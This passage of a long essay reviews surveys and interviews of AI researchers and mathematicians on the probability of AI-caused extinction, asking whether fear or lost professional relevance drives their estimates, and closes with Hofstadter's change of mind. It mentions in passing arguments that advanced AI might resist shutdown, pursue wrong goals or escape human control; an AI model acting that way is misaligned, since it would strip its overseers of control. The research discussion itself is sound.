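Some people also refused to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom worried about losing people like him, so they pressed 28 non-respondents to take part, and three did. The comparison they published covers only when those three expected advanced AI to arrive, so it doesn't show whether non-respondents were less afraid of it. Their letter to the most-cited authors probably discouraged some critics from responding, since it announced that the answers would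 go into Bostrom's forthcoming book and gave its subtitle, "Paths, Dangers, Strategies".

### The AI Impacts series

The research organisation AI Impacts has tried to avoid these problems in four surveys led by Katja Grace. Her team invites every author it can find from leading AI conferences, offers payment (recently $50), and doesn't mention risk in the invitation. It surveyed authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, until 2023, when it expanded to six publication venues.

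The fourth survey ran in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a detailed account. In this series, high-level machine intelligence means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Median probability of extinction or similar | Year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence |
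|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

The 2016 risk estimate covers "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction. Later estimates cover extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

The median doubled between the last two surveys, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Medians can jump like this when people answer in round numbers. According to figures quoted by IFLScience, between 41% and 51% of respondents in 2023 answered 10% or more, depending on the wording. In 2024 the share across all the wordings was 51%. So that share rose by at most ten percentage points while the median doubled.

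The dates and the risk estimates also changed at different times. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers brought forward their expected date for high-level machine intelligence by 12 years, the largest change in the series, while their median estimate of the probability of catastrophe stayed at 5%. If the approach of powerful AI frightened researchers into pessimism, the effect would most likely have appeared that year. It could still have affected a minority, because many individual estimates can change without changing the median.

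The series also can't show whether anyone changed their mind, because AI Impacts compares each year's respondents as a group and doesn't follow individuals. The 2024 invitations went to people who had published in 2023. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. If so, the data include too few of the people who work most closely with the most capable systems.

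AI researchers disagree widely about the risk. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of the 2024 respondents put it at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more. They were also divided over which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Researchers who were simply defending their work would presumably lean towards a faster pace. In November 2026, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Its question was different, so the two results don't establish a trend.

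### Whether worried people answer more often

These low response rates raise the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Grace's main answer is that respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave a median answer of 5%. She also estimates how many respondents could belong to the AI safety community, whose professional focus is reducing existential risk from AI. Only 10.3% said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest. If all of them worked on AI safety and gave the survey's highest answers, removing them would move the median to the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which AI Impacts reports was also 5%.

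Other imbalances in who replied were small or biased the results in the opposite direction. Women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often, and they gave higher than average estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

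These checks make it unlikely that activists produced the 5% median, but they can't show what the majority who didn't respond think. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined to take part a link where they could explain why. Twelve out of tens of thousands used it. Two of the twelve said they wanted to prevent what they expected such research to lead to, for example campaigns to slow AI down.

### How wording moves the answers

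In 2023 AI Impacts asked each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. In the first, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or similar disempowerment. In the second, they estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause it. The third version added "within the next 100 years" to the first.

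The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet the median estimate was 10% for the second version and 5% for the first. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group's answers are inconsistent. Psychologists have long known that people often judge a specific story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, perhaps because it's easier to picture. Something similar may have happened here. The 100-year limit made no difference to the median, although it should lower the estimate of anyone who thinks the disaster might come later.

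Respondents were even less consistent about dates. In 2024 they gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but the equivalent date for the automation of every occupation was 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and Portfolio says the survey team doesn't know why it is so large.

Karger and colleagues (2023) found the most extreme effect of wording. They gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to state the probability of extinction as "1 in X". These answers were nearly a million times lower than the answers to an ordinary percentage question, a reduction that would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

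One possible explanation is that people say "5%" when they mean something tiny. Grace doubts this, because somebody with a minuscule probability in mind would naturally enter 0% or 1%. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher estimates, whereas people who had misstated a tiny probability should lower it on reflection. These are good replies to the claim that respondents misreport a small number they have in mind, but much weaker replies to the claim that many respondents have no number in mind until asked for one.

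Her check on selection supports that second claim. On the questionnaire, "very little" thought meant something like "I can't remember thinking about this". If people in or near that category give the same median as everyone else, 5% may be roughly what an educated person says when asked about a terrible and unfamiliar possibility that they can't rule out. The answer needn't reflect a technical assessment, fear or a bruised ego. Anyone seeking a psychological cause for a respondent's pessimism should first check that the respondent held the belief before the survey.

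### Objections to the framing and the funding

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected complaints about the 2023 survey from people in the field. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because many of them adopted what he called an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that somebody would eventually build high-level machine intelligence, and he thought almost any answer to those could support an alarming headline. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully.

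The complaint about assumptions applies to only some of the questions. The general extinction question refers to future AI advances without telling respondents to assume that those advances will include a machine better than people at everything. The doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer, and Grace largely accepts it. She calls the forecasts inconsistent and unreliable, but still considers them useful because people often used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried, and the survey shows that this is false.

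Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. That's a fair criticism of the general question, but a more specific survey might well have produced more alarming results, since the version of the question that named a cause, loss of control, had the higher median.

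Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers. She suspected that the sample leaned towards junior people who get less email, and noted that AI Impacts hadn't included the main AI ethics conferences. Researchers at those conferences might put more weight on present harms, so leaving them out could raise the survey's estimates.

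Critics also pointed to AI Impacts' funding from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, both connected with effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to human survival. Grace told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces arguing against the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct. She later added that such surveys were easy to fund, so there was little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to paying respondents so that people unconcerned about AI would answer too.

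The criticism of the funding is a debunking argument against the people who ran the survey. It gives readers a reason to inspect the questions, sampling and analysis, which AI Impacts has described in detail. It could also explain why somebody chose to ask about extinction, but it doesn't explain why a researcher in a field such as computer vision, who had never heard of the funders, would answer 10%.

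### People who study the risk for a living

Surveys of people who work on AI risk usually produce higher estimates. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", first because humanity had done too little technical safety research, and second because AI systems hadn't done what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%.

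Those questions cover more than extinction. One respondent pointed out that they might include a future that was far better than the present but could have been better still. Around the same time, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed a similar group, people working in AI safety and governance. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about their results, gives a median chance of an AI-related catastrophe of about 10%, with answers ranging from 0.1% to 100%. The gap between risk specialists and other AI researchers is therefore twofold to sixfold, depending on the survey. By December 2024, the median respondent in the AI Impacts survey also gave 10%. In February 2026, a survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk found a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

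Selection alone could produce this gap, without any wish to matter or influence from colleagues. If 1,000 researchers gave answers distributed like those of December 2024, and 50 from the most pessimistic quarter moved into safety work, the median answer among those 50 would be at least 25%, even if none of them had changed their mind or met their new colleagues.

The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares questioned shows how much selection can affect a survey's results. Before the talk, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times what AI researchers gave in 2023 on nearly the same question. Most of these people didn't earn their living from AI risk, so a professional stake can't explain the difference. Kestin and Soares name self-selection as one likely reason, among others such as the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

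Carlier, Clarke and Schuett also asked their respondents which kinds of catastrophe they expected. Overall, they gave the main scenarios about equal probabilities. People in government and policy thought war and misuse slightly more likely, while those in technical work thought the same of systems that pursue the wrong goal. Perhaps people exaggerate the problem that makes their own job important. They may also know more about it, or have chosen the job because that problem worried them most.

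In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance that unsolved safety problems would cause a permanent and drastic loss of value. In his later survey, only 11 of the 19 respondents who roughly fit that description gave more than 10% on the closest question. He thought the field had changed since 2017, but he also took the result as a sign that he had been overconfident.

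There was also some social pressure to sound less worried, at least for one specialist in AI risk. In a comment on Bensinger's results, someone who had answered a similar survey in 2020 wrote that they had felt uneasy about giving their real probabilities in case it made them or their community look weird, though they gave them anyway.

### Gates's interviews

Questionnaires record researchers' estimates but not the reasoning behind them. In early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had recent papers at NeurIPS or ICML. Gates asked whether they expected general AI, then presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems would fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and the second was instrumental convergence.

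Shermohammed and Gates later analysed the conversations in *Interviews with 97 AI Researchers* (2023). About three-quarters of the researchers thought general AI would arrive eventually, but they were divided over both arguments. Some expected ordinary research to solve the problem along the way, or said developers would test systems before releasing them. Others replied that people have alignment problems too, or that nobody would design an objective that gave a system a reason to resist shutdown. Several were more worried about misuse.

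These technical objections may not have been the real reasons for the researchers' doubts, but they show that many unworried researchers offered more than ridicule.

When Gates followed up about five or six months later, roughly half of those who replied said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and about 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. They were answering the person who had interviewed them, so some may have exaggerated the effect out of politeness, and there was no comparison group of researchers who had spent the hour discussing something else. Still, a single conversation seems to have affected many of them, which would be surprising if their views had been firmly tied to their identity as builders.

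### What researchers think their colleagues believe

The NLP Community Metasurvey came closer to measuring peer influence. It surveyed people in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. Respondents gave their own opinions and guessed how many others would agree. Michael, Holtzman, Parrish and colleagues reported the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022).

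About 36% of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This percentage can't be converted into a P(doom), because one researcher might call something plausible at 1% and another only at 20%, and because a nuclear war could leave many survivors. But it suggests that a sizable minority of the field was seriously worried before ChatGPT appeared.

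Respondents often misjudged their colleagues' views. They thought that nearly half of their colleagues believed scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, when fewer than a fifth did. They also underestimated how many valued ideas from linguistics. Group pressure might therefore lead a researcher to keep quiet, or to drift towards what seems to be the majority view, even when most of her colleagues agree with her.

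Bensinger made the same kind of mistake about his own colleagues. In both cases, people may have overestimated how common a view was because its supporters were so vocal. But misjudging colleagues' views doesn't show that people conformed to them. To measure pressure to conform, a researcher would have to show some respondents the true distribution of opinion and see whether their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe moved towards it.

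### The drivers nobody asked about

None of these questionnaires included questions about whether researchers felt afraid, whether their speciality still mattered, or whether working on AI made them feel important. Müller and Bostrom recorded academic discipline and self-rated expertise. AI Impacts asked how much thought people had given to the subject and how concerned they were about various scenarios, and Bensinger asked about employers and types of work. These details help to describe who is worried, but they are poor measures of motive. The metasurvey's guesses about colleagues come closest to measuring what drives the worry, but they record what respondents believed about the group, not how much that belief affected them.

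AI Impacts could add such questions fairly easily. It wrote to around 20,000 authors in both 2023 and 2024, and some must have answered both times, so it could follow individuals over time if it found a way to match their answers without exposing their identities.

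## Researchers whose specialities lost importance after ChatGPT

The relevance explanation is easiest to check in a field where many researchers suddenly and involuntarily lost their speciality. This happened in natural language processing (NLP) between about 2020 and 2023, and several teams interviewed those affected. If the explanation is right, these researchers should have become more pessimistic about human survival than colleagues whose specialities still thrived.

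### How one model replaced many systems

For decades, NLP researchers usually built a separate system for each task. To make software that could tell positive film reviews from negative ones, a researcher would collect thousands of reviews, label them by hand and train a program that could do nothing else. Translation, summarisation and question answering each had their own data, methods and specialists.

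In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a type of neural network that turned out to improve greatly when people trained larger versions on more text. A year later Google released BERT, a transformer that other researchers could adapt to many tasks with a little extra training. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the field's main archive cited BERT. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in June 2020, often didn't need the extra training. A user could describe a new task in three or four lines of ordinary English, and the model would attempt it. ChatGPT brought this way of working to the public on 30 November 2022.

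A general model could often do the specialists' tasks without their hand-labelled data, clever methods or knowledge of how language works. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers for an oral history of the change. One of them, Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania, got early access to GPT-3 and tried it on his recent students' dissertation topics. He thought he could now reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years, and he describes the experience as a "career-existential crisis".

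### What the researchers lost

Researchers can lose relevance in several ways, most obviously by losing a problem to work on. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Quanta that the problems many researchers were working on disappeared in a day. Tom McCoy, a linguist at Yale, said that a rival's work often makes a single project pointless, but ChatGPT did this to entire types of research. A week after ChatGPT's release, somebody at a leading NLP conference asked whether it would be the last one. Some PhD students formed support groups. Liam Dugan, a student at Pennsylvania, said that nobody he knew quit, though some became cynical or stopped trying very hard.

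Something similar happened in 2005. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) describes a talk that year in which Franz Och of Google showed that his translation system kept improving as he gave it more text, up to more than a trillion words. One of the paper's four authors was there and remembers a visibly shaken audience. Established academics expected funders to reject their grant applications, and students despaired over unfinished dissertations. But by 2013 an academic group with modest hardware had convincingly won a competition for translation into English. Saphra and colleagues conclude from this history that gaps in computing power are temporary. They didn't survey anyone, and they acknowledge that the computing needs of today's language models have grown much faster than hardware has improved.

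Researchers can also be left working on the same problem without the resources to compete. *Choose Your Weapon* (Togelius and Yannakakis, 2023) compares an academic whose topic attracts DeepMind or OpenAI to the owner of a small-town shop when Walmart opens next door. It cites an OpenAI experiment in which an AI learned to make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft. The experiment used 720 graphics processors for nine days and cost a few hundred thousand dollars, more than even a lab with $50,000 for computing could have paid. Gururaja and colleagues interviewed a researcher who feared the creation of "an upper class of AI", but their interviewees at large technology companies also felt short of computing power.

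A researcher's standing can also rise as the problem they worked on disappears. Callison-Burch testified before Congress, and Ellie Pavlick of Brown University, who had hardly ever spoken to a journalist, appeared on the television programme 60 Minutes. Nazneen Rajani's manager at Hugging Face told her that the company had fired part of its research team and that she should choose between two kinds of language-model work. The same upheaval helped her raise money for a startup. A questionnaire that asked only whether these people felt less relevant would group very different experiences together.

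The third loss is confidence that people can do something machines can't. Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist at Princeton, told Quanta Magazine about a student who showed her a paper with her name on it and asked if she could answer some questions. She leafed through it and everything looked like what she would write, but ChatGPT had written it. Fellbaum says that such systems make people ask where humans fit in, and that this question and the consequences for education keep her awake at night. Douglas Hofstadter similarly feels that machines diminish the human mind. A researcher who had lost nothing at work could feel this just as strongly.

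These losses would probably affect estimates of catastrophe differently. An academic who can't match a company's resources has a reason to want the company slowed down, and so might find warnings about its products more appealing. Someone who stops believing that human abilities are special may expect machines to become more capable, and that expectation is part of the technical case for the risk. It's less clear why losing a research problem would make anyone expect extinction.

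### What they said about catastrophe

None of the 19 researchers in Quanta's published account mentions human extinction. The closest reference is a chapter title that uses the crater from the dinosaur-era asteroid as a metaphor for ChatGPT's effect on the field. This is weak evidence that the researchers didn't fear extinction, because Quanta didn't publish its questions and edited the conversations for length. Some may not have been asked about it, or their comments may have been cut.

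Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 26 NLP researchers between November 2022 and May 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Their published questions covered funding, software and how the field had changed. They did not ask about catastrophe, but they did ask whether people had concerns about the direction of the field, which gave anyone preoccupied with extinction a chance to mention it. The concerns they report are about other things, such as the abandonment of every approach but one, the secrecy of company research and an obsession with benchmarks, the standard tests on which systems compete. Interviewees may well have taken "the field" to mean research, though.

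They also interviewed only people with at least three publications in NLP or a closely related field, which they acknowledge left out many junior researchers and some people who had given up on NLP. Those groups may have lost the most. One interviewee described colleagues from linguistics departments who had left because the focus on machine learning alienated them, but nobody in either set of interviews could say what such people thought about human survival.

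Some of the words these researchers use can be mistaken for evidence that they fear catastrophe. Saphra and colleagues open by saying that many NLP researchers are having an "existential crisis", meaning that they don't know what is left to study. Togelius and Yannakakis address "depressed AI academics" in their subtitle and explain that they mean "depressed" in the everyday sense of unhappy or hopeless. Both hold tenured posts and say they are writing mostly for junior colleagues. They offer 13 strategies, including giving up, and say they wouldn't want to stop AI's development even if they could. So in at least this case, researchers who resented the companies' advantage wanted to be able to compete again.

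Quanta's interviewees had many other worries. Yejin Choi, then working on the limits of language models, was concerned about hype. She had shown that the latest GPT models, which seemed good at multiplication, did badly once the numbers had three or four digits. Tal Linzen of New York University found it confusing to pretend to have a scientific conversation with people who had a stake in a company that might be worth $50 billion. Others talked about current or near-term harms. Rajani recalled that GPT-3 would output "no" when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India complained that the field had long neglected all but the five most prominent languages.

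The translation researchers' loss in 2005 resembled the one after ChatGPT, but a better translation program gave little reason to think that machines might escape human control. If losing one's relevance were enough to produce catastrophic pessimism, some of it should have appeared then. Saphra and colleagues describe people worrying about grants and dissertations, but nobody seems to have asked them about the survival of humanity, so the episode is only weak evidence that the loss isn't enough by itself.

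Two of the people Quanta interviewed moved closer to work on AI risk. Julian Michael, who was a PhD student when BERT appeared, now calls himself an alignment researcher, and says in the same answer that NLP has to some extent become irrelevant. Sam Bowman left New York University for Anthropic. Both seem to have taken the subject seriously before most of their colleagues' specialities lost importance, which makes them awkward examples for the relevance explanation. Bowman says he noticed the power of scale, and expected the stakes to rise, while checking benchmark results in the BERT period, before GPT-3. Both men also helped write *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, the metasurvey that asked about catastrophe months before ChatGPT's release. Still, Michael remembers researchers dropping many projects as soon as BERT came out, so a milder displacement had already begun.

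### Whether displaced specialists play the systems down

Displacement could also make researchers less worried about catastrophe. Someone who has spent 20 years studying grammar has a motive to believe that a model built without knowledge of grammar doesn't really work. That belief would probably reduce their worry, since a system that understands nothing seems unlikely to take over the world.

Several of Quanta's interviewees underestimated these systems. In 2017 McCoy's research team considered studying transformers but concluded that they were a passing fad. Dugan dismissed colleagues who believed that scaling would lead to general intelligence, until ChatGPT came out. Christopher Potts, who chairs Stanford's linguistics department, remembers planning to show his group that GPT-3 was "a party trick" by giving it logic questions he expected it to fail. After several tries, he had to admit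 to them that it was much more than that. If wishful thinking shaped his expectations, it didn't stop him from changing his mind after he tested the model.

Anna Rogers, a computer scientist in Copenhagen, said she wasn't concerned, because she didn't think the problem of language was solved and only someone who did had reason to be upset. This might be a defence against a painful thought, but people with a higher opinion of the new models often said something similar. Some researchers interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues spoke of "solving NLP". When asked what they meant, most hedged, saying that a dataset or a benchmark could be solved but that a problem rarely or never could.

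Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, calls the field's shift towards chatbots a dead end. In 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, she and Alexander Koller argued that a model which learns only the form of language, from statistical patterns in text, can't learn its meaning. Bender didn't become less prominent after ChatGPT either. In the first half of 2023, she counted only five workdays without a call or message from a journalist. Her argument could be wrong, and critics such as Michael have attacked it at length, but a loss of relevance doesn't explain well why she made it.

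Academics who spend their days looking for language models' failures may also come to underestimate the models, even if their pride isn't involved. Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees described a cycle in which researchers first rush to apply a new method to everything and then start looking for its flaws. Togelius and Yannakakis recommend that academics find ways to break large models, because they can still afford to.

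Enthusiasts can be just as defensive. When Choi published her results on multiplication, people who did no experiments themselves asked whether she had done hers correctly, which had never happened to her before. She said it was almost as if she had hurt their baby.

### Engineers who build the replacement

By 2025 the engineers who build language models faced a similar problem. That August, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how they used Claude, the company's AI model, and interviewed 53 of them. On average they reported using it in about 60% of their work, although more than half thought they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of it.

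Some interviewees spoke directly about losing relevance. One was optimistic in the short term but expected AI eventually to do everything and "make me and many others irrelevant". Another felt they came to work every day to put themselves out of a job. A third had been programming for 25 years and said feeling competent at it was a core part of their professional satisfaction. By contrast, another engineer had expected to feel scared or bored by now, but felt excited to be able to do so much more. Anthropic thought the difference depended on which parts of the job people found meaningful.

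Anthropic doesn't report how many people felt replaceable, and it couldn't have learned this from its *Claude at Work Survey*. The survey's 24 items are all about respondents' jobs and their use of AI tools, with none about feeling replaceable or about catastrophe. Anthropic asks for the respondent's name in the first item, and employees might well hesitate to tell their employer, under their own name, that its product frightens them. The company acknowledges that the lack of anonymity may have made the answers more positive.

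For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 about automating AI research, including its dangers. Twenty of them considered it one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common concerns were that power would become concentrated and that progress would speed up out of public view. Neither is extinction, though a pessimist might see both as steps towards it.

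Field and colleagues also found that academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading AI companies about explosive growth, in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster. If a loss of standing made people expect the worst, academics should have been the more alarmed group. The result fits better with displaced researchers playing the technology down. But company researchers may also be less sceptical because they know more about the latest systems, or because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join a company. The sample is also small and far from random. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten came through personal recommendations and contacts from a training programme in AI safety.

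### Mathematicians in 2026

Most mathematicians are not AI experts, but they are a useful comparison group. AI threatens to displace them, but they did not build it, so few of them need to defend an image of themselves as its beneficial creators. Any effect of losing relevance should therefore be easier to see in them than in AI researchers.

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions in September and early October 2026 for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*. An AI system had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture in May, and an AI-generated solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, was announced in September. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the last couple of months.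 One worried that AI had devalued every paper they had written before it arrived. Another expected an age "when human efforts become unimportant".

Brandenberger and colleagues describe the survey as an informal temperature check and warn against treating it as rigorous. It spread through departmental mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, so the most anxious people may have been the most likely to fill it in. Almost all respondents replied before 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 further problems.

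Older mathematicians have also described a loss of human distinctiveness. The essay *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (March 2026) describes the discomfort of seeing AI do things "we once thought we were uniquely able to do" and raises the question of why academic mathematicians have jobs. Avigad (2026) reports in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* that the people he talks to seem to worry less about losing their jobs than about how AI will change the experience of doing mathematics.

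One respondent to the survey of young mathematicians said the main career change they were considering was a move into AI safety, if they became "sufficiently worried about existential AI risk" and believed they could make a difference. This person already had strong personal reasons to be upset about AI, yet treated the danger to humanity as a separate question that they hadn't settled. One answer can't show what is typical, but it does show that a person can worry about AI for personal reasons without fearing for humanity.

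### The missing measurement

| Study | Who took part | Feeling replaceable | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* | 480 NLP researchers, 2022 | Not asked | Asked, before ChatGPT |
| Gururaja and colleagues | 26 NLP researchers, 2022–23 | Asked only about changes in the field | Not asked |
| Quanta Magazine | 19 current and former NLP researchers, published 2025 | Discussed at length | Questions unpublished, and nobody quoted mentions extinction |
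| Anthropic | 132 staff surveyed and 53 interviewed, 2025 | Came up in interviews | Not in the questionnaire |
| Field and colleagues | 25 AI researchers, 2025 | Not a main topic | Asked about risks and how to reduce them |
| Brandenberger and colleagues | 268 early-career mathematicians, 2026 | Asked about careers and motivation | Not asked |

None of these studies measured both feelings of replaceability and estimates of catastrophe in the same people, so they do not directly support the claim that losing relevance makes AI experts expect catastrophe, or the claim that it makes them complacent. The metasurvey's respondents gave their views on catastrophe before ChatGPT, so a follow-up survey of them would be a good first test. It could compare those whose speciality collapsed with those whose speciality survived.

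Even if such a study found a link, bias wouldn't be the only explanation. One engineer Anthropic interviewed worried much more about oversight than about their own skills. People need to understand code to check what Claude has written, but they may lose that understanding if Claude does most of the coding. For this engineer, the same process makes them less necessary as a programmer and less able to catch an AI system's mistakes. Whether people can control AI systems is a technical question, so an engineer who noticed their own skills fading could reasonably raise their estimate of the danger.

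## How Hofstadter, Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in 2023

The interviews with displaced language researchers rarely recorded both what people expected from AI and how they felt about it. Douglas Hofstadter, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio described both in public within a few months of each other in 2023. All three had long believed that machines as capable as people were far off, and gave up that belief around the time of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Their accounts allow a rough check of whether their feelings or their forecasts changed first. But three eminent men who chose to talk about their fears can't show what is typical, and they were mostly recalling past states of mind.

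### Hofstadter's two fears

Hofstadter is a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). The book argues that a self is a "strange loop", in which a system models the world, finds itself in the model and changes as a result. He thought a machine could in principle have such a loop, but that building such a machine would take hundreds of years. As late as 2022, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless". When asked how many parts the Andromeda galaxy would break into if a grain of salt fell on it, GPT-3 had answered an infinite number.

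A year later, in a podcast interview posted in June 2023, he said his core beliefs about the world were collapsing. He thought about AI practically all the time, and it depressed him in a way that nothing had for years. He felt "diminished" and "extremely inferior" next to systems that knew vastly more and worked vastly faster than he did.

In that interview, he said he expected machines to eclipse humans soon, though part of him thought it would take five years, part of him thought 20, and part of him had no idea. He was much less sure that machines would destroy humanity, which he called "certainly conceivable" but not clear, and he gave no probability for it. He thought that people, if they survived, might understand the machines as little as cockroaches understand people.

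This makes Hofstadter a catastrophic pessimist if being eclipsed by AI counts as a disaster comparable to extinction, and he seems to feel that it does. But his fear doesn't fit well with the usual argument for catastrophe, because solving alignment wouldn't relieve it. He would still feel inferior to a perfectly obedient machine that wrote better music than Chopin.

His technical reason concerned how language models work. To produce each word, a model passes signals through its network in one direction, from input to output. Hofstadter had never thought deep thinking could come from a network without internal loops. The model does loop in a sense, because it adds each new word to the text and then processes the longer text, but he had expected something much richer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the same surprise in *LLMs and self-referentiality* (September 2026). He writes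 that many young readers of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* concluded that self-reference would be central to AI, yet nobody had to build it into today's models. He doesn't count feeding words back into the model as self-reference.

Hofstadter had a theory of what intelligence required, and machines seemed to manage without those things. That's a good reason to expect capable machines sooner, but it is almost no evidence about whether they would kill anyone. He offered no separate argument about their goals or about whether people could control them.

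### Whether his fear came before his forecast

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who wrote her doctorate under Hofstadter, recorded his earlier fears in a 2019 book. It opens with a meeting at Google in May 2014, where he told about 20 engineers that he was terrified. Publishers Weekly's review, *Artificial Intelligence*, quotes his fear that "a superficial set of brute-force algorithms could explain the human spirit". Several of the engineers had gone into AI because of Hofstadter's own book. Mitchell thought they looked mystified, even embarrassed.

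Hofstadter's fear had begun years earlier with EMI, a program that composed music in the style of famous composers. He played one of its imitation Chopin mazurkas on his piano and found it deeply troubling. He later had a pianist play an EMI mazurka and a little-known one by Chopin to an audience at the Eastman School of Music, and many of the faculty mistook EMI's for the real Chopin.

In 2014 Hofstadter strongly doubted Ray Kurzweil's prediction that self-improving machines would soon overtake people, but he worried that Kurzweil might be right. His fear therefore came at least nine years before his 2023 forecast. Mitchell published her account of it before ChatGPT existed, so later events can't have influenced what she wrote. That makes her account better evidence than most people's memories of how they changed their minds.

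The fear explanation requires this order of events, but the rest of the record doesn't support it. If terror raised Hofstadter's estimates, they should have gone up in 2014 or earlier. Instead he was still mocking GPT-3 eight years after the Google meeting, and changed his forecast only when better systems appeared. His dread in 2014 was also conditional. He said that if a small chip could trivialise minds like Chopin's and Bach's, it would destroy his sense of what humanity was about. A person can dread something for decades without expecting it, as most parents dread losing a child.

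His fear may even have kept his forecast down, since every foolish answer from a machine reassured him. There is some second-hand evidence of this in *Strange Recursive Loops Versus Natural Recursive Spirals*, where the blogger kwnorton quotes at length from a paper that Hofstadter published in a Royal Society journal in May 2026. kwnorton writes with AI assistance, so the exact wording needs checking against the paper. In one of Hofstadter's examples, a model gave sensible advice about stacking a book, some eggs and a nail, then added that the upright nail's sharp tip would stop it from rolling off. Such blunders revive his doubts about whether these models have concepts at all, and he says that "having this doubt is a huge relief to me".

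Hofstadter feels relief when machines fail, which gives him a motive to underestimate them. But according to kwnorton, he now concedes that language models do something like passing the Turing test, which requires a machine to converse like a person. He also suspects that a machine with a real "I" may exist by 2033, and he thinks people should be very afraid of that.

Mitchell had much the same training and attended the same meeting, but Hofstadter's distress puzzled her. She thought at the time that human-level AI was more than a century off. She has since told Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*, in August 2026, that she never would have dreamed that training models on human language and images could get this far. But although she had badly misjudged the pace of AI, she didn't share her old supervisor's terror in 2023. This may be because Hofstadter felt a greater need for the human mind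 to be profound. He had spent his life arguing that it was, and shallow imitations of it hurt him long before he thought they might replace it.

### Hinton's argument about copying

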